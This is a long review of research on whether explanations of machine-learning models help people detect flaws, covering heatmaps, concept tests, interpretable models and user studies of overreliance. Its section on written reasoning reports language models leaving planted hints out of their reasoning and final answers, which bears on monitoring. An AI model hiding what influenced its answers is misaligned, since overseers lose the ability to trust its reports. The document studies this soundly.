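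The researchers trained models to judge a child's stage of growth from a hand X-ray, to grade arthritis in a knee and to name the breed of a dog. They added a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a background blur to the training images for one class. For example, they pasted the letters "MGH" onto the hand X-rays in the pre-puberty class. Models trained on these images in the ordinary way relied on the added feature.

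To confirm the reliance, they defined a spurious score for the class *j* that carried the signal:

score = P( model predicts *j* after the signal is added | model did not predict *j* before )

If the tag moves 180 of 200 X-rays from other classes into "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its scores stayed below 0.1 for every class and every signal.

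They then compared explanations in three ways:

- The known-signal measure takes a flawed model and a tagged image, and compares the explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. A close match is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure gives the same untagged image to a flawed and a sound model. A close match between the two explanations is bad, because an engineer with only ordinary images would see nothing unusual.
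- The false-alarm measure gives both models a tagged image. A close match is bad here too, because the sound model looks flawed.

The researchers compared heatmaps using an index of visual similarity, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

Heatmaps did fairly well at showing the tag in images that contained it. On the hand X-rays, the known-signal score ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. For the blur, it was at most 0.21, so the heatmaps failed even though the researchers knew what to look for. False alarms were common. On the dog pictures, sound models ignored the tag, yet their heatmaps scored 0.73 to 0.81 for similarity to the ideal heatmap of a tag-dependent model. Guided Backprop did best at showing a known tag but was also the most prone to false alarms. Earlier work cited by Adebayo and colleagues found that methods of this type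 hardly respond to the weights in a network's later layers, which may be why Guided Backprop's heatmaps look similar for sound and flawed models.

The paper also concludes that heatmaps give no warning when the signal is unknown, but its cause-for-concern scores are weaker evidence for this than the text suggests. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, roughly "weak similarity" on the paper's own scale, so the heatmaps of flawed and sound models did differ on ordinary images. But an engineer has no sound version of her model to compare against, and a heatmap can be different without looking wrong. It would also help to know how similar the heatmaps of two sound models are, since no two training runs produce the same network.

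Concept tests found the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but missed the blur. The tests raised few false alarms. When they covered only parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist, the results for flawed and sound models looked alike. The method can therefore help confirm a flaw that someone already suspects, but it does not show which flaws to test for.

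Training-example ranking has a similar limit. For a tagged X-ray, it ranked more tagged images among the most influential examples when the model was flawed, but the user has to pick a tagged X-ray and then notice what the examples have in common. One standard quality check, which counts how many of the top examples share the test image's class, was misleading. Flawed models scored better on it than sound ones, presumably because all the tagged images belonged to one class.

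Finally, the researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals and others did not. The median answers were:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
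|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and a concept test rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, participants who saw any explanation of the flawed model rated it 3, while those who saw only predictions rated it 4. Explanations may have made people slightly more doubtful without showing them what was wrong. But a one-point difference is weak evidence, because warned participants who saw only predictions rated the flawed model above the sound one.

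Heatmaps have exposed some real flaws that nobody planted. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. This fits the experiment reasonably well, since the tag was visible, appeared in the images people inspected, and obviously had nothing to do with horses. The lender's postcode is harder to catch because it looks like an ordinary fact about an applicant, and people would have to know about the factory to find it suspicious.

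### Signs that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often contain the information even when people cannot see it. They first showed that the visual similarity index can be a poor measure. On simple test images, artificial heatmaps that were perfect by design scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure, while heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965.

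They then replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each planted signal they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models, and taught the classifier to tell explanations of 70 flawed models from explanations of 70 sound ones. Its accuracy on the other 60 models is the method's score, and 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The idea comes from information theory. The lowest error that such a classifier can reach, in bits, is

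minimum loss = 1 − *D*

where *D*, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of explanations are. If the sets are identical, *D* is 0 and the classifier can only guess.

Accuracy ranged from 57 to 100 per cent. Heatmaps did best on pictures of coloured three-dimensional shapes, at 99 to 100 per cent, even when the pictures lacked the planted signal and came from classes unrelated to it. A person would see nothing odd in the heatmaps for those pictures.

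So the failure that Adebayo and colleagues found comes at least partly from the limits of human perception. This does little to help their engineer, because the classifier learned from 70 models that all had the flaw it was trained to detect, while she has only one model and does not know what its flaw might be. The pictures were also far simpler than X-rays.

### Searching for unknown signals automatically

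Several papers from 2026 try using a program to guess the signal, since the difficulty may be that people have to guess it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) deals mainly with classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Such classifiers often learn shortcuts, such as treating a negative word as a sign of contradiction.

In UNMASK, a language model reads training examples without their correct answers and proposes surface patterns, writing each as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The method then uses statistical tests to keep the patterns associated with a particular answer in two separate parts of the data. Another language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's prediction changes.

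Ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The rewriting step confirmed that BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, relied on nine of them, and that its successor RoBERTa relied on six. The researchers chose these models so they could check the results against shortcuts that earlier work had established. One pattern multiplied the odds of "contradiction" by ten in the data, but neither model relied on it. A strong correlation in the training data therefore does not prove that a model uses it. On a collection of online comments, the search also found patterns that covered six of the eight identity groups that researchers had labelled by hand, missing "male" and "female".

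UNMASK can only find shortcuts that can be written as true-or-false rules, so it misses shortcuts such as a style or a topic. The rewriting may also change more than the pattern, although 94 of 100 rewritten examples checked kept their correct answer.

For images, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for the signal in a model's mistakes. Take a model that has learned to recognise waterbirds partly by the water behind them. It tends to miss a waterbird photographed in a forest, and to see a waterbird when a landbird stands by a lake. The researchers break down the model's internal values into about ten recurring components per class, some of which correspond to backgrounds. For each mistake, they calculate the small change in those values that would push the model towards the right answer. A component is suspicious if the correction tends to add it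 to missed cases and remove it from false alarms:

bias score = ½ × (share of missed cases where the correction adds it + share of false alarms where it removes it)

In the bird pictures, the highest-scoring components mostly represented backgrounds. When the researchers suppressed these components, accuracy in the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 46 to 64 per cent. The method worked less well on a set of celebrity photographs, where a model for recognising blond hair relied partly on gender. The suspicious components seemed to represent hair length and shape, and none closely matched gender. Suppressing them still raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by about ten percentage points.

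The method needs correct answers and enough mistakes. This would be a serious problem for the lender, which has no repayment records for the people it refused.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, avoid the need for correct answers. They study models that search for images matching a phrase. A captioning program describes every image, and a second program compares how often each described item appears among the top results and in the whole collection. When one model searched a set of faces for "person", Asian women were over-represented in the top results by 18.7 percentage points. The captions may contain errors, but a short derivation shows that these need not reverse the result. If the captioner reports an item with probability α when it is present and β when it is absent, the expected difference is

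observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

The direction is therefore right whenever α exceeds β, provided the captioner is equally accurate for the top results and the rest. Parent and colleagues still cite the 2022 finding on unknown and invisible signals as an unsolved problem. Their own tool relies on captions, which would probably not mention a slight background blur.

Other approaches need different assumptions. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how concepts connect inside an image model and flags those the model relies on but that rarely appear with the object in unbiased data. The method in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for spurious correlations in the changes that further training makes to a model's weights. Its mathematical guarantee does not hold when its assumptions fail, and the paper suggests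 that people then use their knowledge of the field to inspect the strongest changes.

An independent test by Delzer and Bender was less encouraging. They examined SpRAy, an older tool that clusters large numbers of heatmaps so that users can see the different strategies a model follows. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, of which as few as 10 broke the spurious pattern. SpRAy struggled with these datasets, especially when the signal was complex, such as gender. They also found that explanation-based methods for repairing a model generally did better than the alternatives, so explanations may be more useful once someone knows about the flaw.

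The 2026 methods partly overcome the failure, because users no longer have to name the signal in advance, as long as the tool can represent it. Users still have to decide whether a signal is spurious. An automatic search of the lender's model might well list the postcode alongside income and debts, and someone would have to know why the district is a bad guide. The main tests also used datasets with well-known shortcuts. In a harder test, one team would plant a flaw and another would search for it. Researchers have done this with a planted objective in a language model, and the teams' access mattered a great deal.

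### The case for readable models

The best-known success in finding a hidden flaw came from reading a model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a US research project in the 1990s that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but a readable rule-based model trained on the same data included a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

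The pattern in the data was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made these patients appear low-risk. Testing on held-back records would not have revealed the problem, since the asthma patients in those records had received the same care. The team decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

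Caruana and colleagues went on to build a model that people can read in full and that predicted about as well as the opaque methods they compared it with. Its basic form is

score = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(blood pressure) + …

Each *f* is a curve that a doctor can inspect, and the model adds a few terms for pairs of inputs. Unlike logistic regression, the model allows risk to rise steeply at one age and level off at another. The asthma effect appeared again, and an expert could remove it by editing a single term. Amsterdam's Smart Check was a later model of the same type.

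In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, users cannot tell which explanations belong to the other 10 per cent.

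Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data is a table of meaningful facts such as age or criminal record. She gives the example of a list of three short rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts. She argues that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

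Her argument about accuracy seems stronger than her argument about explanations. A Shapley value is not meant to reproduce the whole model, so it can correctly answer a narrow question about one applicant. But if an equally accurate readable model exists, the lender has little reason to settle for narrow answers. The dispute then depends on how often such a model exists, which developers can find out only by trying to build one.

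Finding a fault in a readable model also requires a reader who can recognise it. Doctors knew at once that the pneumonia model was wrong to treat asthma as protective. But no one could tell from OxRec's published formula that the software had swapped two versions of it, and reading Smart Check did not explain why its bias had reversed.

The main objection is that the approach does not scale to images and language. A scoring table works because each line refers to something meaningful, but a single pixel or word fragment means little, and large language models have billions of weights. One compromise is a concept bottleneck, a model that first predicts concepts chosen by experts, then bases its answer only on them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that predictions of knee arthritis improved significantly when experts corrected the intermediate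 concepts. However, experts have to label the concepts for each new task, and nobody has a list of the concepts a chatbot would need.

For language models, researchers have instead tried to make the internal values readable afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a long list of internal values as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for one concept. Lee and colleagues describe several problems with this: changing one entry often affects several behaviours, the same change can have different effects on similar inputs, and different entries can seem to explain the same behaviour. In one case, an entry found in chat data and linked to refusing requests did not carry over to ordinary web text.

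Lee and colleagues illustrate the underlying difficulty with an imaginary translation model. If every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a unit that responds to "doctor" looks the same as one that responds to "male". Only examples that break this pattern can show which concept the unit responds to, and so whether the model is biased. The researchers therefore want explanations to yield predictions that a new test could prove wrong.

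This means that Rudin's remedy, using inherently interpretable models, is not available for the systems behind chatbots. It does not refute her argument, which concerns high-stakes decisions such as bail and credit, many of which use tabular data.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a much easier way to see what influenced them. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a remark that, say, a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches from B to C, the remark probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

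In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two models with six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detailed reasoning is not necessarily faithful.

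*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which answered 498 questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints added as text changed 10,276 answers, and the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Bigger models were not clearly more faithful.

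How often the reasoning acknowledged a hint also depended on the type of hint. It acknowledged 79 per cent of hints presented as coming from an answer key obtained without permission, 54 per cent of those that cited an expert, and 36 per cent of those that told the model it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. This complicates oversight, because expert opinions and previous answers are ordinary in real conversations.

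DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Anthropic's test and 74.8 per cent in Young's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between tests, and that the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. A second judging procedure applied to Young's own data gave 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7, so the choice of judge clearly matters. Some answer switches may also have happened by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge. A single percentage for "faithfulness" is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test.

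Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. The instructions may account for part of the gap, since they told the models to select one answer and did not ask them to justify it.

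Written reasoning has a clear advantage over a heatmap or a concept test because it can tell a reader, in words she understands, about an influence she may never have suspected, such as the professor. Reasoning that mentions nothing suspicious is harder to interpret. Suppose an improper hint changed 20 answers out of 100. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 70 per cent of those cases, it reveals 14 of them, and 6 of the remaining 86 answers (7 per cent) are still affected. If it mentions the hint in only 25 per cent, it reveals 5, and 15 of the remaining 95 (16 per cent) are affected. The share was 20 per cent before she read any reasoning, so in the second case she learns very little from reasoning that doesn't mention the hint.

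Young summarizes an earlier study that found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, without planted hints. Another study in the summary argued that a model's written reasoning can still help people monitor it, even if the reasoning does not fully match the model's computation. How long written reasoning will stay useful is uncertain. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it is becoming a less reliable guide to what the most advanced models do.

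## Whether explanations help people notice errors

An explanation exposes an error only if the reader notices that something is wrong. To find out how often that happens, researchers give people advice from an AI system that is sometimes wrong, show an explanation to only some of them, and count how often each group accepts the wrong advice, a mistake they call overreliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) measured overreliance by planting false information in a language model's replies and checking how much it affected people's finished work. People who relied too much on the model kept going back to its replies during the task. Those who relied on it less read the task carefully first and worked more independently after checking a reply.

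### Readable models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear regression, a model that adds up weighted facts about each flat. The model used either two facts or eight, and some participants saw the weights while others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, so only the presentation of the model could explain a difference between the groups.

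The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high for a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who could see the model's weights corrected this prediction less than those who could not. Seeing the weights did help people understand the model, and those who saw the weights of the two-fact version guessed its predictions best. A second experiment, which scaled the prices down to the US median, gave the same results.

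The other two experiments suggest that the display distracted people from the flat. When participants had to estimate each price before seeing the model, those who could see its weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that a flat was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. A readable model may therefore do no harm if something else draws attention to unusual cases.

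Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, identified a weakness in earlier studies that had found explanations helpful: the AI was more accurate than the participants. In one study, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's help 75 per cent. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it gives them no information.

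The study therefore used tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI got 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions right. Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that had most influenced the answer.

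On the beer reviews, people were right 89 per cent of the time with the confidence score alone and 88 per cent when an explanation was added. Explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The same happened with the logic questions. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less there because most of its mistakes were easy to see.

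The AI's confidence score alone was a useful warning of mistakes. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were in the half with lower confidence scores. Explanations that gave reasons for both possible answers did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy.

### Exam problems that people could not check

People who can solve a problem themselves hardly need an explanation of the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, therefore used maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers assigned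 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **No explanation:** the answer alone.
- **One-sided explanation:** an argument that the answer is right, which another model wrote afterwards.
- **Written reasoning:** R1's own chain of thought, in full.
- **Summary:** a short version of that reasoning, similar to what several commercial chatbots show.
- **For and against:** reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

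On one integral problem, R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The for-and-against explanation contained the derivation and a warning that a sign error in one step would give π²/4 + 2, another of the options. People in this condition therefore read objections to right answers as well as wrong ones.

| Condition | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 | Right answers accepted, per 100 | Difference | "False trust" | Rated helpful |
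|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54 | 60 | 6 | 47% | Not asked |
| One-sided explanation | 58 | 74 | 16 | 44% | 83% |
| Written reasoning | 54 | 75 | 21 | 42% | 57% |
| Summary | 51 | 66 | 15 | 44% | 64% |
| For and against | 47 | 68 | 21 | 41% | 72% |

These acceptance rates are the ones the paper reports directly. Its separate table of precision and recall implies nearly the same numbers.

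People accepted the most wrong answers with a one-sided explanation and the fewest with arguments for and against. The paper's main measure ranks the conditions differently. It defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

The formula used by Palod and colleagues divides the percentage of wrong answers people accepted by the sum of the percentages of wrong and right answers they accepted. The result is 54.2 / (54.2 + 60.4), or 47 per cent, with no explanation and 58 / (58 + 74), or 44 per cent, with a one-sided explanation. The group without an explanation therefore did worst by this measure. One-sided explanations persuaded people to accept about four more wrong answers per 100, but also about 14 more right ones, which lowered the ratio. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure for the group without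 explanations to its limited knowledge of the subjects.

They conclude that written reasoning and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the for-and-against version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this conclusion about written reasoning. People who read it accepted as many wrong answers as people with no explanation, and 15 more right ones per 100. These readers told right answers from wrong ones as well as the for-and-against group did, with about 60 per cent of judgements correct in both groups.

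All these differences are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of wrong answers accepted is 37 to 57 per cent with arguments for and against, 44 to 64 per cent with no explanation, and 48 to 67 per cent with a one-sided explanation. A study would need roughly 180 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall from 54 to 47 per cent at the usual significance threshold, even if each person's judgements were independent of one another.

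The paper also uses a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems. The regression compares the for-and-against condition with each of the other four on three outcomes: all judgements, wrong answers and right answers. Two of these 12 tests meet the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05. Compared with the for-and-against condition, people accepted more wrong answers when given a one-sided explanation (*p* = 0.017) and made fewer correct judgements overall when given no explanation (*p* = 0.032). The standard correction for running 12 tests requires a *p*-value below about 0.004, which neither result meets. The fall from 54 to 47 is not significant even without the correction (*p* = 0.16). None of the tests compares the no-explanation condition with one-sided explanations or written reasoning, although the claim that these create false trust depends on that comparison.

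The experiment provides moderate evidence that people notice fewer wrong answers when an explanation argues only one side than when it gives arguments for and against. Which kind of explanation is better overall depends on how often the AI errs. If the acceptance rates stayed the same but the AI was right 90 per cent of the time, people would judge 71 per cent of answers correctly with one-sided explanations and 66 per cent with arguments for and against, because they would reject fewer right answers with one-sided explanations. They would still accept fewer wrong answers with arguments for and against, which matters more if a wrong answer could kill a patient.

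### Wrong explanations and empty ones

The main pattern in Bansal and colleagues' results has held up with newer AI systems. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course, with help from GPT-4o. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, while others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations did not measurably change participants' accuracy, but they increased reliance on the model both when it was right and when it was wrong.

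*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice mistakes in the explanation itself, using a model's written reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. Errors were planted in some of the texts, and each of 800 participants read one text and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They flagged 69 per cent of the texts with a contradiction and 66 per cent of those with an invented detail, but only 39 per cent of those that left out an important step. They also flagged 16 per cent of the sound texts, so the omissions raised the rate by about 24 percentage points. Confident wording made people less likely to flag errors but had no measurable effect on how much they trusted the model.

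Omissions are an important weakness because unfaithful reasoning often leaves something out, such as the planted hints in the experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Young. A missing hint would probably be harder to notice than the gaps in Park and colleagues' texts, since the reasoning can look complete to anyone who does not know about the hint. Park and colleagues also asked participants directly about errors, which probably made them more alert than chatbot users usually are.

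More faithful explanations help people predict an AI's decisions, but the benefit does not rise in proportion to faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs with highlighting meant to mark the part a simulated AI had used. The overlap between the highlighting and the part the AI actually used was 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. After some training, participants predicted the AI's decisions. They did worse at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100, but no worse at 55 than at 70, and the comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Even when the highlighting was fully correct, only some participants predicted the decisions much better than chance.

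Clearly wrong explanations can do harm. Baer and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially non-experts, and at recognising architectural styles. People who learned from incorrect explanations of architecture also did worse when they later worked without the AI.

Other explanations are true but uninformative. Researchers call these "placebic". The idea goes back to a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, which found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested placebic explanations on 189 people who had to choose the best age for someone to start claiming Social Security. A placebic explanation might say that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. A useful one would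 add that the person was likely to live long enough to gain from waiting for larger monthly payments.

Participants practised on ten cases, with one kind of explanation or none, and then took a test without help. Their average error was 2.5 years after useful explanations, 2.9 after none and 3.1 after empty ones. Empty explanations were statistically equivalent to none, within a margin of half a year. Yet people who received them were as satisfied with the AI as people who received useful ones, so a satisfaction survey could fail to distinguish an informative explanation from an empty one. This result is limited, because participants were no more satisfied with their practice session after empty explanations than after none.

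Good explanations sometimes improve people's judgement. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), people who saw explanations based on content or on social information identified misinformation better than people who saw mismatched explanations or none. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes mixed evidence. Some experiments found that explanations made people more accurate and better at judging when to rely on the AI, while others found that explanations made people rely on it too much when it was wrong.

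Explanations may help most when they direct people to something they can check. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Being able to check would also explain why a note about an unusual flat worked better than a list of weights. But it is at most part of the reason explanations help, because Palod and colleagues' own participants could check very little and still seem to have gained something from written reasoning.

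### Four different measures of success

Suppose the lender shows its loan officers an explanation with every decision and wants to know whether this helps them notice errors. It could ask whether they are satisfied with the explanations, trust the model, or understand it. Or it could slip in some applications that the model gets wrong and count how many the officers catch. These measures can give conflicting results, and only the count directly answers the lender's question.

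People's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them notice errors. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people rated one-sided explanations as the most helpful, although they accepted the most wrong answers with them. When participants called the written reasoning helpful, they accepted the AI's answer 87 per cent of the time, and 56 per cent of their judgements were correct. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted only 36 per cent of answers, and 67 per cent of their judgements were correct. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful reasoning were wrong, so reasoning that readers dislike may still help them reject wrong answers.

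People can also trust a model for the wrong reasons. Park and colleagues found that people's trust in a model was strongly correlated with whether they agreed with its verdict (0.82). Trust was negatively correlated with noticing an error (−0.45), so people who trusted the model more tended to flag fewer errors. But lower trust isn't always better. If the lender's model is right about nearly every applicant, officers who distrust all its decisions will make more mistakes.

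Studies need to test understanding separately because people misjudge how much they have understood. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own understanding matched their ability to predict the AI's decisions only when the explanations were fully correct. Some participants predicted the decisions well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Even people who understand the model may not notice its errors, as the study of New York flats showed.

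People also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. Someone who sees that a figure lowered an applicant's score may conclude that the applicant should increase that figure, which does not follow. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision and found that they often filled gaps with plausible guesses. Giving them more kinds of explanation did not reliably correct the guesses. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that stated what an explanation could not show and offered another explanation that answered the question. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions.

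A test of error detection has to include cases that the AI gets right, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. One simple score is the difference column in the table of Palod and colleagues' results:

ability to distinguish = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A person who accepts or rejects everything scores zero. A high score does not mean that people can correct the errors they notice. For example, a loan officer might sense that a refusal is odd but be unable to identify the postcode as the cause. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore measures separately how often people recognise a wrong answer and how often their feedback leads the model to a correct one.

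### What short online studies leave open

Most of these participants were members of the public who spent perhaps 20 minutes on an unfamiliar task for a few dollars. Many may hardly have read the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 per cent of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed the instruction. In 45 per cent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice.

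Carelessness only partly explains why participants missed the hidden instruction. It appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what every participant had already decided, so they had little reason to read on. Participants generally spent about half as long on the advice when the AI agreed with them. They also did reasonably well, raising their accuracy from 66 to 72 per cent after seeing the advice. When the AI contradicted them, they changed their minds 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong.

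A radiologist or an experienced loan officer may well be better at noticing errors, because professionals know their field, can look up other records, and may have to answer for a mistake. They also use the same system for months and can learn where it fails. Two cases support this expectation. In the bird experiment, wrong explanations did less harm to people who knew birds, and doctors were immediately suspicious of the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective.

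But experts are not always careful. Xuan and colleagues cite a study that found widespread misuse of explanation tools among data scientists, who are trained to understand models. Busy professionals may also have less time per case than paid volunteers. And the AI in these experiments was wrong in 16 to 50 per cent of cases, so participants had frequent reminders to be careful, whereas someone who sees one error a month could easily stop checking.

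The experiments also mostly test whether people notice a wrong answer in a single case, rather than a fault in the system. The nurse's refusal may look reasonable to an officer who sees it alone, but after 30 explanations with the same postcode near the top, the officer might wonder about the district. A 20-minute study with unrelated cases cannot show whether that would happen. A better experiment would place a known fault in a system that professionals use for several weeks, with safeguards for the people affected, and compare how soon the professionals find the fault with and without explanations.

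### Testing the system instead of explaining it

If explanations often fail to expose errors, the money may be better spent on testing, as the philosopher Alex John London argues for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, because experience had shown that it worked. London adds that a convincing theory of why a treatment should work can make people slower to check whether it does. On this view, a hospital should ask for evidence that a model is accurate and improves care, and should not reject a reliable model because nobody can explain it.

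Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reach a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They point out that a heatmap may show that a model relied on the correct part of a chest X-ray, but not which features it used there, and that a doctor is likely to assume a sensible reason. They recommend thorough testing on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues complain that the usual explanation methods clarify single predictions but neglect the checks that determine whether the results are trustworthy. However, they want to extend explanation to those checks rather than replace it.

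Outcome data exposed several of the faults in deployed systems, while explanations exposed none. But a test finds only the faults somebody thought to test for. Twelve yes-or-no facts about an applicant define 4,096 possible groups, so a test set of 10,000 loans would contain two or three people per group on average. The lender cannot compare all the groups, and a good overall result could easily hide the unfair treatment of nurses from one district. An explanation that lists the postcode at least suggests which comparison to make. Old records can also distort the results of every test that relies on them, as they did with the pneumonia patients.

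London could answer that a bad test should be replaced with a better one, such as granting loans to a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. The lender would only lose money on some bad loans. A similar trial of the pneumonia model would have meant sending asthma patients home to find out whether they died. Testing in use therefore seems the better choice when mistakes do little harm and outcomes arrive quickly. Looking for bad reasons in the model beforehand is much more valuable when a test would injure people, even if readers miss many of those reasons.

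The experiments on overreliance mainly weaken the case for explanations as a safeguard for people who make individual decisions. They are less relevant to developers and investigators, and Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help with development and audits. An investigator who finds the postcode suspicious can run a thousand applications through the model with and without it, which a loan officer usually cannot do with 30 applications to decide by the end of the day.

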